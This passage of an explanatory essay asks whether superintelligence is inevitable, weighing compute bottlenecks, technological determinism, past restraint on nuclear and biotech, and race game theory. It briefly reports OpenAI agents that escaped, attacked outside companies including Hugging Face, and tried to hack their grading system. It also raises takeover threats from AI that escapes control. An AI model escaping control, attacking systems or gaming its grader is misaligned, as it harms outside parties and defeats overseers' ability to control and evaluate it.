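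### Ways around the queue

Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's estimate of r, considers the compute bottleneck one of the strongest objections to a software-driven explosion. He replies to it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He first addresses a version from Epoch AI, whose researchers borrowed a σ of 0.7 from American manufacturing. That value implies that progress could reach at most about five times today's pace.

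Davidson thinks studies of manufacturing are a poor guide to whether a shortage of computing power would hold an explosion back. They often cover periods in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by only about a factor of two, while an explosion would change it by several factors of ten. They also measure the effect of adding workers, rather than of making them smarter. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but a speed-up of six times would already exceed a ceiling of five.

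Davidson also argues that compute isn't really fixed, because if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. But Chan and colleagues point out that better algorithms also make training frontier models more efficient in the same proportion. The frontier moves too, and the number of near-frontier experiments the chips can run stays the same. More efficient algorithms therefore help only if researchers can learn what they need from experiments that fall further and further behind the frontier.

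So a lot depends on small experiments. Researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones. Davidson also points out that over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. But the number of researchers grew too, which could have hidden a slowdown. And the leading companies' own budgets grew enormously, so each of them may have run as many near-frontier experiments as before.

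Some direct evidence also counts against relying on small experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others which found that one part of training became about 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale, but 2.5 times at frontier scale. Some of the best ideas evidently help mainly in large models, so a small test could miss them. A shortage of compute would then also limit progress after the research was finished, because a company would need bigger training runs to benefit from the findings. But the pattern may exist partly because companies expected to have ever more compute, and so had little reason to look for methods that work best at small scale.

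Another reply is that better researchers choose better experiments. In some situations, AI models can already predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work, according to Chan and colleagues. But the gain from choosing better is limited. If one experiment in twenty now leads to an improvement, a researcher who never ran a useless one would get at most twenty times as much from the same chips.

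Davidson thinks σ is most likely between about 0.83 and 1, which puts the ceiling at 32 times today's pace or higher. One of his reasons is that a ceiling below ten times seems implausible to him, given everything that abundant researchers could try. He admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. Overall, he estimates a 10–40% chance of an explosion despite the bottleneck. An explosion here means that, within a year, better software improves AI as much as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute would.

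### Newer estimates

Research in 2026 has clarified the question but not settled it. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, describe the pair's earlier findings as inconclusive. They propose that AI companies give teams random amounts of labour and compute and measure how much progress each team makes. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

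In a more recent paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) found an explosion in 49% of his simulations, though he warns against reading this as a probability. The result could easily mislead here because his model leaves out the compute needed for experiments. The model does include a σ, with a central value of 0.61, but he took it from earlier models of economic growth, and it describes how well one research task can replace another.

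Tadepalli adds another way for chips to limit progress. A fixed stock of chips can run only so many AI systems doing research, and when AI learns to do new research tasks, the same chips have to cover more work. The AI workforce can then grow only if the software needs less computing power to run. He estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort produces 1.07 doublings of software efficiency, and an explosion needs more than one. The plausible range runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so efficiency could easily grow too slowly for an explosion.

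AI systems that do research also compete with their own experiments for chips. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues, who cite this figure, think the share is still small, but if it keeps rising, a company will have to choose between using its chips to run more AI researchers and using them to run more experiments.

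More chips cannot remove every limit on the speed of research. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that many steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones. Extra chips let a company run more experiments at once, but they don't make each one finish sooner, and a large training run can take three months or more. Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably lead to an explosion, but it may come later than the usual models predict if the ability to divide up research improves more slowly than the number of AI researchers grows.

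### Chips, factories and electricity

The calculations above hold compute fixed, but it is growing fast. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Capacity to run AI agents has grown faster, mostly because newer chips suit them better. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026), Epoch AI reports that this capacity, counting all chips sold to date, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, though it expects that pace to slow.

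In the CES function, the ceiling rises in proportion to compute. If σ were 0.5 and a company's compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the maximum pace of progress would be twice today's pace at the start, five times after one year and 12.5 times after two. That would be very fast, but chip production would limit it, however many AI researchers the company had. If progress depends on near-frontier experiments, the extra compute helps only to the extent that companies don't spend it on bigger training runs.

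Factories and data centres take years to build. Epoch AI estimated that significantly upgrading a chip factory takes about two years, in an analysis from when the largest AI supercomputer needed about 300 megawatts. A 1.2-gigawatt campus in Abilene, Texas, was also due to take two years, and Meta's larger Hyperion site four or five. An explosion that began in 2027 and lasted a year would therefore have to run mainly on chips and buildings that companies had already ordered. By September 2026 the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, had an estimated 946 megawatts for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

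Electricity is another limit. The International Energy Agency expects data centres worldwide to use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, November 2026), about double the 485 terawatt-hours of 2025 (Enlit World, *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, April 2026). The agency says slow grid connections are holding back growth, along with shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a working unit. Projects planned in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and companies will not build all of them.

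If chip sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would supply about sixty times as much computing power at the end of 2030 as in mid-2026. But the agency expects electricity use to grow only a little more than twofold over a slightly longer period. Chips will do more work per unit of electricity, and AI will take a larger share of data centres' power, but these changes probably can't make up the whole difference. Growth in compute therefore seems likely to slow further, even if nobody tries to slow it.

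### A shortage and a decision

A queue for grid connections delays AI without anyone deciding to slow it. It could push superintelligence back by years without contradicting three of the four readings of the inevitability thesis. Reading 1 allows for any delay. Readings 2 and 3 concern what a single actor or a coalition could bring about on purpose, and an accidental delay is no evidence that either could cause one deliberately.

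Reading 4, that the date is fixed whatever anyone does, is harder to defend if compute matters, because the supply of compute depends on investments, permits and factory orders that people could decide differently. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The objectors were probably thinking more about their neighbourhoods than about superintelligence, and a company that loses one site can look for another. The cancellations therefore do little to weaken reading 2, but they show that part of the supply depends on political choices.

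Reading 3 depends heavily on σ. If σ is low, a coalition that limited chips would slow research sharply, however many AI researchers a company could run on its existing chips. If σ is high, the company could make up for some of the missing chips with more and better researchers, at least for a while. Someone who expects a compute bottleneck to prevent an explosion therefore has a reason to think that governments could slow AI on purpose, provided they can agree to limit chips and enforce the agreement.

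## Is the course of technology fixed in advance?

Governments would gain little by limiting chips if nobody could change the course of technology. Technological determinism is the view that nature and economic incentives settle which inventions people make and in what order, and that human choices hardly matter. Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, hold a strong version of this view. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which reaches the bottom even if people build barriers across it.

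They make four claims:

1. People discover technologies rather than choose them, usually soon after the earlier inventions they depend on.
2. Civilisations that never met developed the same basic technologies.
3. People can hold a technology back only if it has a good, cheap substitute or would take a long time to pay off.
4. Advanced AI has no such substitute and would pay off quickly, so AI that replaces human workers entirely is bound to come.

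### Inventors who arrive together

The evidence for the first claim is better than critics usually admit. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, working independently on opposite sides of the Atlantic, found the same way to smelt aluminium. In 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. The technology writer Kevin Kelly's 2009 essay *Progression of the Inevitable* gives dozens more examples. At least 23 people invented incandescent light bulbs before Edison. In a 1974 survey of 1,718 American scientists, 46% believed someone else had beaten them to a result once or twice, and another 16% said this had happened more often.

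Kelly's best example comes from the Second World War, when secrecy kept nuclear scientists in different countries, and even within the United States, from sharing their work. Six teams still independently arrived at the four-factor formula, which engineers use to calculate the critical mass for a chain reaction.

But the teams did very different things next. Four mostly ignored the formula as mere theory. Two used it in experiments, and one of those built a bomb. A few good physicists could find the formula, but building the bomb took a government willing to spend about $2 billion in 1940s money and employ more than 100,000 people. Frontier AI is more like the bomb, because even though the ideas spread quickly, someone still has to decide to pay for the data centres.

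Simultaneous invention shows that a technology can arrive at much the same time even if one inventor drops out. If Bell had given up on the telephone, Gray would have introduced it at about the same time. This is good evidence for reading 2 of the inevitability thesis, that no single actor can change the date. It is hardly evidence for reading 3, that no feasible coalition can change it, because nobody was trying to stop all the telephone inventors at once.

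Kelly also relies on the psychologist Dean Simonton, who studied 1,546 discoveries and compared how many had two independent discoverers, how many had three, and so on. The numbers followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare chance events produce. Kelly infers that individual inventors are replaceable and that luck largely decides who finds what. But the same distribution implies that some possible discoveries have no discoverer. If possible discoveries averaged one discoverer each over a given period, about 37% would have none.

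Inventions can also arrive very late. Glassblowing is about 2,000 years old, yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, as Étienne Fortier-Dubois notes in Asterisk magazine. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, describes a more harmful delay. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans a year.

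Barnett and colleagues estimate that the compute for a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Two years is a short wait compared with eleven for penicillin or 1,300 for the hourglass, but it was short because many people were working on such models and investors were paying them to do so. *Technocalvinism* (Drago 2025), a reply to Mechanize by Luke Drago, co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, lists some of the decisions that led to this. Google published the design that modern language models use when it could have kept it secret. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, with donors who expected no return. Drago concludes that such choices brought general AI decades closer. "Decades" is a guess, but even a couple of years would refute reading 4, that the date is fixed whatever anyone does.

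### Civilisations that never met

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found a civilisation that had developed separately from his own for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues observe that it nevertheless had irrigation, street grids, currency, the concept of zero, tax officials and a standing army. They conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and that societies eventually find it.

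The wheel is an awkward exception, because the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. The Maya built raised limestone roads, one more than sixty miles long, and carried everything along them on foot. Historians often explain this by the lack of animals to pull carts. Drago answers that people could have pushed handcarts or wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry loads, not to pull carts. Large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas also never developed the state, although it is on the Mechanize list of things that civilisations converge on.

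These examples refute the strict version of the claim, that the same problems always produce the same solutions in the same order. They are weaker evidence against a looser version, that every technology arrives eventually. Wheeled transport did come to Mexico, with the Spanish, so a determinist can say that the Aztecs only delayed it. Drago expects this reply and calls it unfalsifiable, since no evidence can count against it. He is right, and a claim that allows a delay of several thousand years is also not much use as an argument against slowing AI down.

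A determinist might also object that ancient societies are the wrong evidence to use. The economic historian Robert Heilbroner thought that capitalism acts as an "economic force field", giving technical change a direction that it lacked in ancient China or Rome. In *No True Scotland*, the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas examines this defence by considering five criteria for a properly technological society: its monuments, its lasting art, how well its people lived, how long it held out against rivals, and what it contributed to the industrial revolution. None of these clearly separates technological societies from the rest. Neolithic Britons built Silbury Hill, a mound comparable in volume to the pyramids of Giza, and one archaeologist estimated that it took at least as large a share of their resources as the space programme took of America's. Historians still disagree about the causes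 of the industrial revolution, the most tempting dividing line, so nobody can be sure which earlier technologies led to it.

Maas makes a good case for counting ancient societies as evidence of what people could have built. Heilbroner's point still largely holds on the question of speed, because a Maya city faced far less pressure than a company whose competitors release a new model every few weeks. Maas accepts that we can learn more from recent societies, which resemble ours more closely.

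Kulveit objects that even if nobody has steered technology so far, humanity may be getting better at acting deliberately on a large scale, and a civilisation that could do so would be able to choose how its technology develops. This is more a hope than a finding, but determinists have not disproved it.

### Curves and the laws of physics

Ray Kurzweil bases his determinism on historical data. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that each generation of technology provides better tools for making the next, so progress speeds up. Growth from any single method follows an S-shaped curve, levelling off as the method reaches its limits, and then a new method takes over. He counts five in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Across 49 machines, he found that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years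 between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He expected the 21st century to produce roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

Such smooth curves look like the work of a law of nature, and Kelly cites them as evidence of inevitability because they hardly waver when people try to shift them. But Kurzweil's own equations point the other way. He writes V for the computing power that a dollar buys, W for the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N for spending on computing. In slightly tidier notation, his assumptions are:

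V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂NV

Substituting the first into the second and dividing by W gives a growth rate of c₁c₂N, which is proportional to spending. If spending stays constant, computing power grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. Kurzweil assumes that spending also grows exponentially, so the growth rate does too. Nothing in the model requires people to spend this money, and if they spent half as much, each doubling would take twice as long. This dependence on spending fits the history of chips, where companies increased their research effort about eighteenfold to keep up a steady pace.

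Kurzweil also has a much longer chart, which runs from the first living cells to the personal computer, with ever shorter gaps between milestones. Adam Becker criticises it in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a chapter of a book about Silicon Valley's visions of the future. People remember many recent events and few distant ones, so any list of milestones thins out as it goes back. Kurzweil's leaves out gunpowder, Newton's physics, the germ theory of disease and the railway. His biological milestones are mostly steps towards human beings, which makes evolution look as if it was directed towards us. Kurzweil found the same pattern in lists from fifteen other sources, but their compilers were all looking back from roughly the same date. Someone who drew the chart in 1900 would probably have found progress speeding up towards 1900.

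Some of his forecasts have held up better than his law. He wrote that by 2019 chipmakers would run out of ways to shrink transistors on flat chips and would start stacking them. Tsu-Jae King Liu, dean of engineering at Berkeley and a board member at Intel, told Becker that chipmakers now do this, though she doesn't expect the number of transistors per unit of volume to keep growing exponentially. The cost per transistor has risen in the most recent generations of chips.

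Effective accelerationists go further and appeal to physics. Their early manifesto draws on the physicist Jeremy England's proposal that matter under a steady supply of energy tends to arrange itself to absorb and give off more of it. Living things do this well, and intelligent civilisations do it on a larger scale, so on this view the universe favours bigger and cleverer civilisations. Markets continue the process by directing money to whoever uses resources most cleverly. Effective accelerationists see AI as the next stage, so they think anyone who tries to stop it is resisting thermodynamics.

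Even if England is right, a physical tendency doesn't determine when something will happen. Life on Earth stayed single-celled for well over a billion years without breaking any law of thermodynamics, so a fifty-year treaty to slow AI presumably wouldn't break one either. The same laws apply on Mars, which has no civilisation, so they don't guarantee that one will develop. And if whatever happens is the will of the universe, a slowdown would be too, since regulators are as much a part of the physical universe as engineers. The claim about markets is stronger, because profit clearly does steer research in some directions. How strongly it does so, and whether laws can resist it, are historical questions.

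### The record of restraint

Mechanize's third claim, that attempts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", matters most for AI, and historians can test it. A fair test requires judging the size of the advantage before checking whether anyone held back from developing the technology. Drago suspects the Mechanize founders of doing the reverse, and concluding that a technology can't have been decisive because nobody developed it.

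Barnett and colleagues cite three failed attempts to restrict a technology. Catholic monarchies tried to control the printing press, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, and the United States treated strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s, a policy that collapsed within five years. In each case the technology already existed, and at most a few governments were trying to stop it from spreading. These are good examples of how hard it is to contain a useful invention, but they don't show what happens when most of the countries that could build something agree not to.

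Other attempts have lasted longer:

| Technology | What people held back | For how long | By what means | What they gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Their spread to more countries | Since the 1960s | Treaty, inspections, export controls, alliances | A powerful deterrent |
| Nuclear power in the United States | New reactors | No approvals from 1978 to 2012 | Safety rules, high costs, local opposition | Low-carbon electricity |
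| Human reproductive cloning | All attempts | Since the late 1990s | National bans and stigma | Very little for decades |
| Human germline editing (changes that children inherit) | Births from edited embryos | Since the mid-2010s, with one known breach | National bans, professional norms, prison | A way to prevent some inherited diseases |
| Recombinant DNA (splicing genes from different organisms) | The riskier experiments | Months for the pause, several years for strict rules | Agreement among scientists, then conditions on public funding | A short delay to a valuable industry |
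| Biological weapons | Development and stockpiles | Since the 1970s | Treaty without inspections | Little, for countries with nuclear weapons |

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for Mechanize, and its founders call them the true test. No conventional weapon comes close to replacing them, and any country that has them is much harder to invade. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine do today. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states pursued or considered, most of which they abandoned. Some of these states had a substitute of a kind in a US promise to defend them. Still, many governments that could have built an overwhelmingly powerful weapon decided not to.

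The nuclear record is much less encouraging about preventing the first country from getting the weapon. Nobody stopped the United States from building the bomb, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came more than twenty years later. The record is a hopeful precedent if the main worry about superintelligence is who else will get it. But if the first superintelligence could escape human control, limiting the number of owners afterwards would come too late.

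Nuclear power fits the Mechanize account better, because coal and gas could do the same job. But substitutes don't fully explain how much countries use it. France and the United States both had access to coal and gas, and to much the same technology, but they made different decisions. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, while the United States gets about a fifth.

Drago adds that people can create a substitute where none exists. Wind and solar power once cost far more than fossil fuels, and governments subsidised them until they could compete. He presents this as a case of differential technological development, speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. He puts renewables' share of electricity at close to half, but worldwide it is about a third. The example is also better evidence that a good technology can be sped up than that a bad one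 can be held back, since the world still burns enormous amounts of coal.

Mechanize's founders concede that cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample", but argue that a cloned child takes decades to grow up, so no country has lost much by waiting. That seems right, and it applies to germline editing too, since parents who carry a genetic disease can usually avoid passing it on by screening embryos. Yet both cases needed little formal coordination. Grace points out that countries have barely pursued human genetic modification, even though it might make them more competitive and no global agreement forces them to abstain. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

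The pause in recombinant DNA research was short, and the field was small enough for many of its leaders to attend one meeting. Scientists called for a halt to certain experiments in 1974, then met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, where they agreed on stricter precautions for riskier experiments and ruled out some experiments altogether. The authorities relaxed the rules as fears faded. Bacteria were making human insulin by 1978 and companies were selling it by 1982, so the caution did little to delay useful products. Asilomar shows that researchers can stop, agree on precautions and start again, but not that they would do so with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake.

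The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons shows that a country can sign a ban on a technology and then cheat. The treaty had no inspectors, and after signing it the Soviet Union secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history for about two decades, employing tens of thousands of people. Most other countries seem to have complied, but they had little reason to cheat, since germs are slow, unpredictable and dangerous to the side that uses them.

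Another of Grace's examples involves a large medical benefit rather than a weapon. From the 1970s to the 2000s, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Antibiotics treat many of these infections, but they are plainly not a good enough substitute for a vaccine. Grace concludes that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces against them "are feebler than commonly thought".

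### How much of this applies to AI?

AI is worth more money, sooner, than almost any technology people have held back. In *Paths Untaken*, Maas lists conditions that helped earlier restraint: long development with an uncertain payoff, no profitable products along the way, a single institution in charge, and public dislike of the technology. He thinks AI has these features weakly or not at all. Companies have sold every generation of AI while developing the next, and the sales help pay for that development. None of the cases in the table combines large immediate profits, great military value and restraint before anyone had built the technology.

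A longer list of cases may not close that gap. Maas has collected about 160 possible examples of delay, restraint or abandonment, but says many still need investigation. Some of the technologies may simply have been bad. The United States gave up on nuclear-powered aircraft, for instance, but they were expensive as well as dangerous. The record could also understate restraint, because people remember the weapons states built more than the plans states dropped, and easily assume that an abandoned project could never have worked.

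Even so, Mechanize's third claim makes AI look harder to restrain than it is. Barnett and colleagues compare countries that adopt AI with countries that go without it, but a slowdown at the frontier wouldn't require anyone to go without it. Companies could keep using and selling the models they have, and could probably spend years finding new uses for them. They would forgo the extra value of the next models over the current ones. That value could still be very large, especially for an army, but existing AI is a partial substitute for better AI, and by Mechanize's own account, substitutes make restraint easier.

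Advanced AI might also harm whoever builds it. Grace argues that nobody has an incentive to build a machine that would destroy them, however clever it is, so no deep economic force pushes people to build it. But developers who think the risk is small, or that it will fall mostly on other people, still have an incentive to build the machine. The expected advantage of superintelligence therefore depends partly on how safe people believe it is, and evidence can change that belief.

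Kelly writes on his blog, The Technium, that some tinkerer will sooner or later build almost anything that people can build, but that few inventions become common. Gene-edited children exist but are not common, and they have changed the world little. The comparison with cloning is too comforting in this respect, because software is easy to copy, so a single superintelligence might be enough to change everything. However, a lone tinkerer who can edit an embryo can't yet train a frontier model, which takes a data centre that is hard to hide.

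### What gets invented, and when

The fourth claim is that full automation is bound to come. The Mechanize founders compare two ways of cleaning rooms. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a factory can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. They apply the same reasoning to most jobs and conclude that AI that replaces workers should eventually outcompete AI that helps them.

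Drago replies that people will pay well for tools that keep them employable. But employers decide whom or what to employ, and they will often choose whatever costs least. Drago also thinks that the few researchers who can advance the frontier have real power over what companies build, and cites Meta's reported offer of a billion dollars to one of them. That point has weakened since he wrote in October 2025, because AI now does much more of the research. Full automation therefore seems plausible in the long run, provided that no law prevents it, but the Mechanize founders' own phrase, "in the long-run", doesn't specify when.

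In *Are Technologies Inevitable?* (2022), the economist Matt Clancy argues that the details of technological history could have been very different. He reasons that inventors have explored only a few of the enormous number of ways to combine existing ideas, and that whichever technology gets an early lead tends to attract the money and talent that keep it ahead. But he adds that only a few of the combinations may be useful, and that people can discover the same laws of nature by many routes. He therefore suspects that the major kinds of technology tend to appear eventually, while policy can have a big effect on "the timing, sequence, and details".

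On this view, something like superintelligence may be very likely to arrive if civilisation lasts long enough (reading 1), but that does not settle when. Grace describes a habit of treating any force as either zero or infinite, so that a temporary delay counts as no delay. The attempts at restraint described above have lasted from several months, for the pause in gene splicing, to more than half a century so far, for the limits on the spread of nuclear weapons. There is probably less room to delay AI than most of those technologies, because so many well-funded groups are working on it at once. How much less depends on whether those groups could hold back together.

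## Does competition make a slowdown impossible?

Vinge argued in 1993 that competition would defeat any attempt to hold back. He wrote that advances in automation bring such large economic, military and even artistic advantages that forbidding them by law or custom "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought the singularity follows from people's natural competitiveness and the possibilities of technology, and that people can at most influence how it starts.

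A ban in one country often does work out this way, which supports reading 2 of the inevitability thesis, that no single actor can change the date. But Vinge held something closer to reading 3, so he must have thought that governments would fail to stop AI even if they all wanted to. Such a failure can happen, and game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, helps explain when.

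### The race as a game

Imagine two AI developers, which could be companies or countries. Each decides whether to slow down or race without knowing what the other will do. The numbers show how good each result is for each side:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1, though both would have got 3 by slowing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and promises don't solve it, because each side still gains by breaking its word.

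Many people in the industry see their own situation this way. In July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier, according to the programmer Simon Willison. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that they blamed "intense competitive pressure" for keeping any company from slowing down alone.

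The dilemma depends on the lone racer's payoff of 4, which it gets only if it wins and nothing goes badly wrong. If an AI built in a hurry could escape its developer's control and cause a catastrophe that harmed the developer too, that payoff might fall to 2. When B slows, A would then get 3 by slowing and only 2 by racing, so neither side would gain by breaking an agreement to slow down.

Mutual racing is also still stable, because a side that slows alone gets 0 instead of 1. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. A's best choice depends on how far it trusts B to slow. If A thinks B will slow with probability p, A's expected payoff is 3p from slowing and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing, so slowing is better if p is above one half. If the lone racer's payoff were 2.5, p would have to be above two thirds,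 and at 3 no amount of trust would make slowing better.

The danger could also be so great that losing is better than racing. If two racers took so many risks that each could expect a payoff of −1, each would do better to slow down whatever the other did. Anyone who believes the danger is that great should stop even if nobody else does.

These payoffs are invented, and the real ones are hard to know. But developers act on the payoffs they believe they face, so a developer that thinks the risk is zero will still expect a payoff of 4. Much of the argument over whether competition rules out a slowdown is therefore about how dangerous AI is.

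Cheating is less attractive if the developers face the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. If each side responds to cheating by racing from then on, a developer that cheats gets 4 once and 1 in every later round. It would gain from this only if it valued each round less than a third as much as the one before. AI companies release new models often, so they have many chances to respond to each other. But if the first superintelligence gives its owner a permanent advantage, there may be no later round in which to punish cheating. People who expect a sudden intelligence explosion therefore have the most reason to want an agreement, but also to doubt that it would last.

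### Winning by taking fewer precautions

Developers can also get ahead by skimping on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

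A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. If a team lowers its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), capped at 1, which is full safety. With μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

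They also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. If μ is 2, so that the range of capability is twice what a team can gain by dropping every precaution, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
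| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Nobody knows the values of μ and e for AI, so the results are useful only for comparing cases. More enmity makes disaster more likely, and more teams usually do too, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With μ at 6 and e at 0.5, the risk is about 2% with two teams but only 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

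Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised that information makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak can try to make up for this by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has less room for precautions. When everyone knows everything, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e. A lead of 0.3 buys a safety level of 0.3 at full enmity and 0.6 at half enmity. (When capability and enmity are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.)

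This seems to count against publishing test results that rank AI models, but Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race leaves out agreements between teams. They suggest that coordination could move teams away from the equilibrium, and they note that secrecy makes trust harder to build. Teams that have agreed to slow down need to know whether the others are slowing down too. The information that increases the risk is about capability, and a developer could let outsiders check its precautions without telling rivals how good its models are.

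The model does not support the claim that nobody can slow AI. Every team in it could take longer and build something safer, and a team does so when it has a bigger lead or cares less about losing.

### The September calls for a slowdown

In September 2026 the heads of several competing companies said publicly that they wanted to slow down. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). Four days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking the whole industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities.

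Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping build its successors. The second was that a group of OpenAI's agents escaped in July, attacked outside companies, including the AI model host Hugging Face, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group with similar aims could take over a large share of the computers on the internet.

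He proposed three steps, which developers and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
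3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to the first step, which lets each side check on the other, but did not promise to slow its research while others carried on. He was offering to help turn a prisoner's dilemma into an agreement. He had thought a pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

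The other leading American developers endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, wrote "Dario is right", although he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

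Endorsing an essay commits a company to very little, so the endorsements are weak evidence of what the companies would do. They are better evidence of what the companies' leaders believe. If the leaders of four rival companies all think racing is dangerous to themselves, they may be playing the stag hunt. But they could have said the same things while privately expecting to win.

### "You first"

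David Sacks, an investor who had been Trump's adviser on AI, replied that OpenAI and Anthropic didn't need anyone's permission. According to Berkowitz, he dared them to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they didn't, the proposal was an election-season trick or "just another bid for regulatory capture," meaning an attempt by the industry to get rules written for its own benefit. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) had found merit in a similar complaint about the July letter, that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself.

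Sacks is right that a company can slow down alone, but refusing to do so doesn't prove that it is insincere. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer that sincerely prefers that both sides slow down will still race if it has to choose alone. His dare is harder to dismiss if the two companies could act together. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei thought that some of the most useful kinds of coordination would need government support. A small slowdown would also hurt the leader less than the table suggests, because the leader could give up part of its lead and still be ahead.

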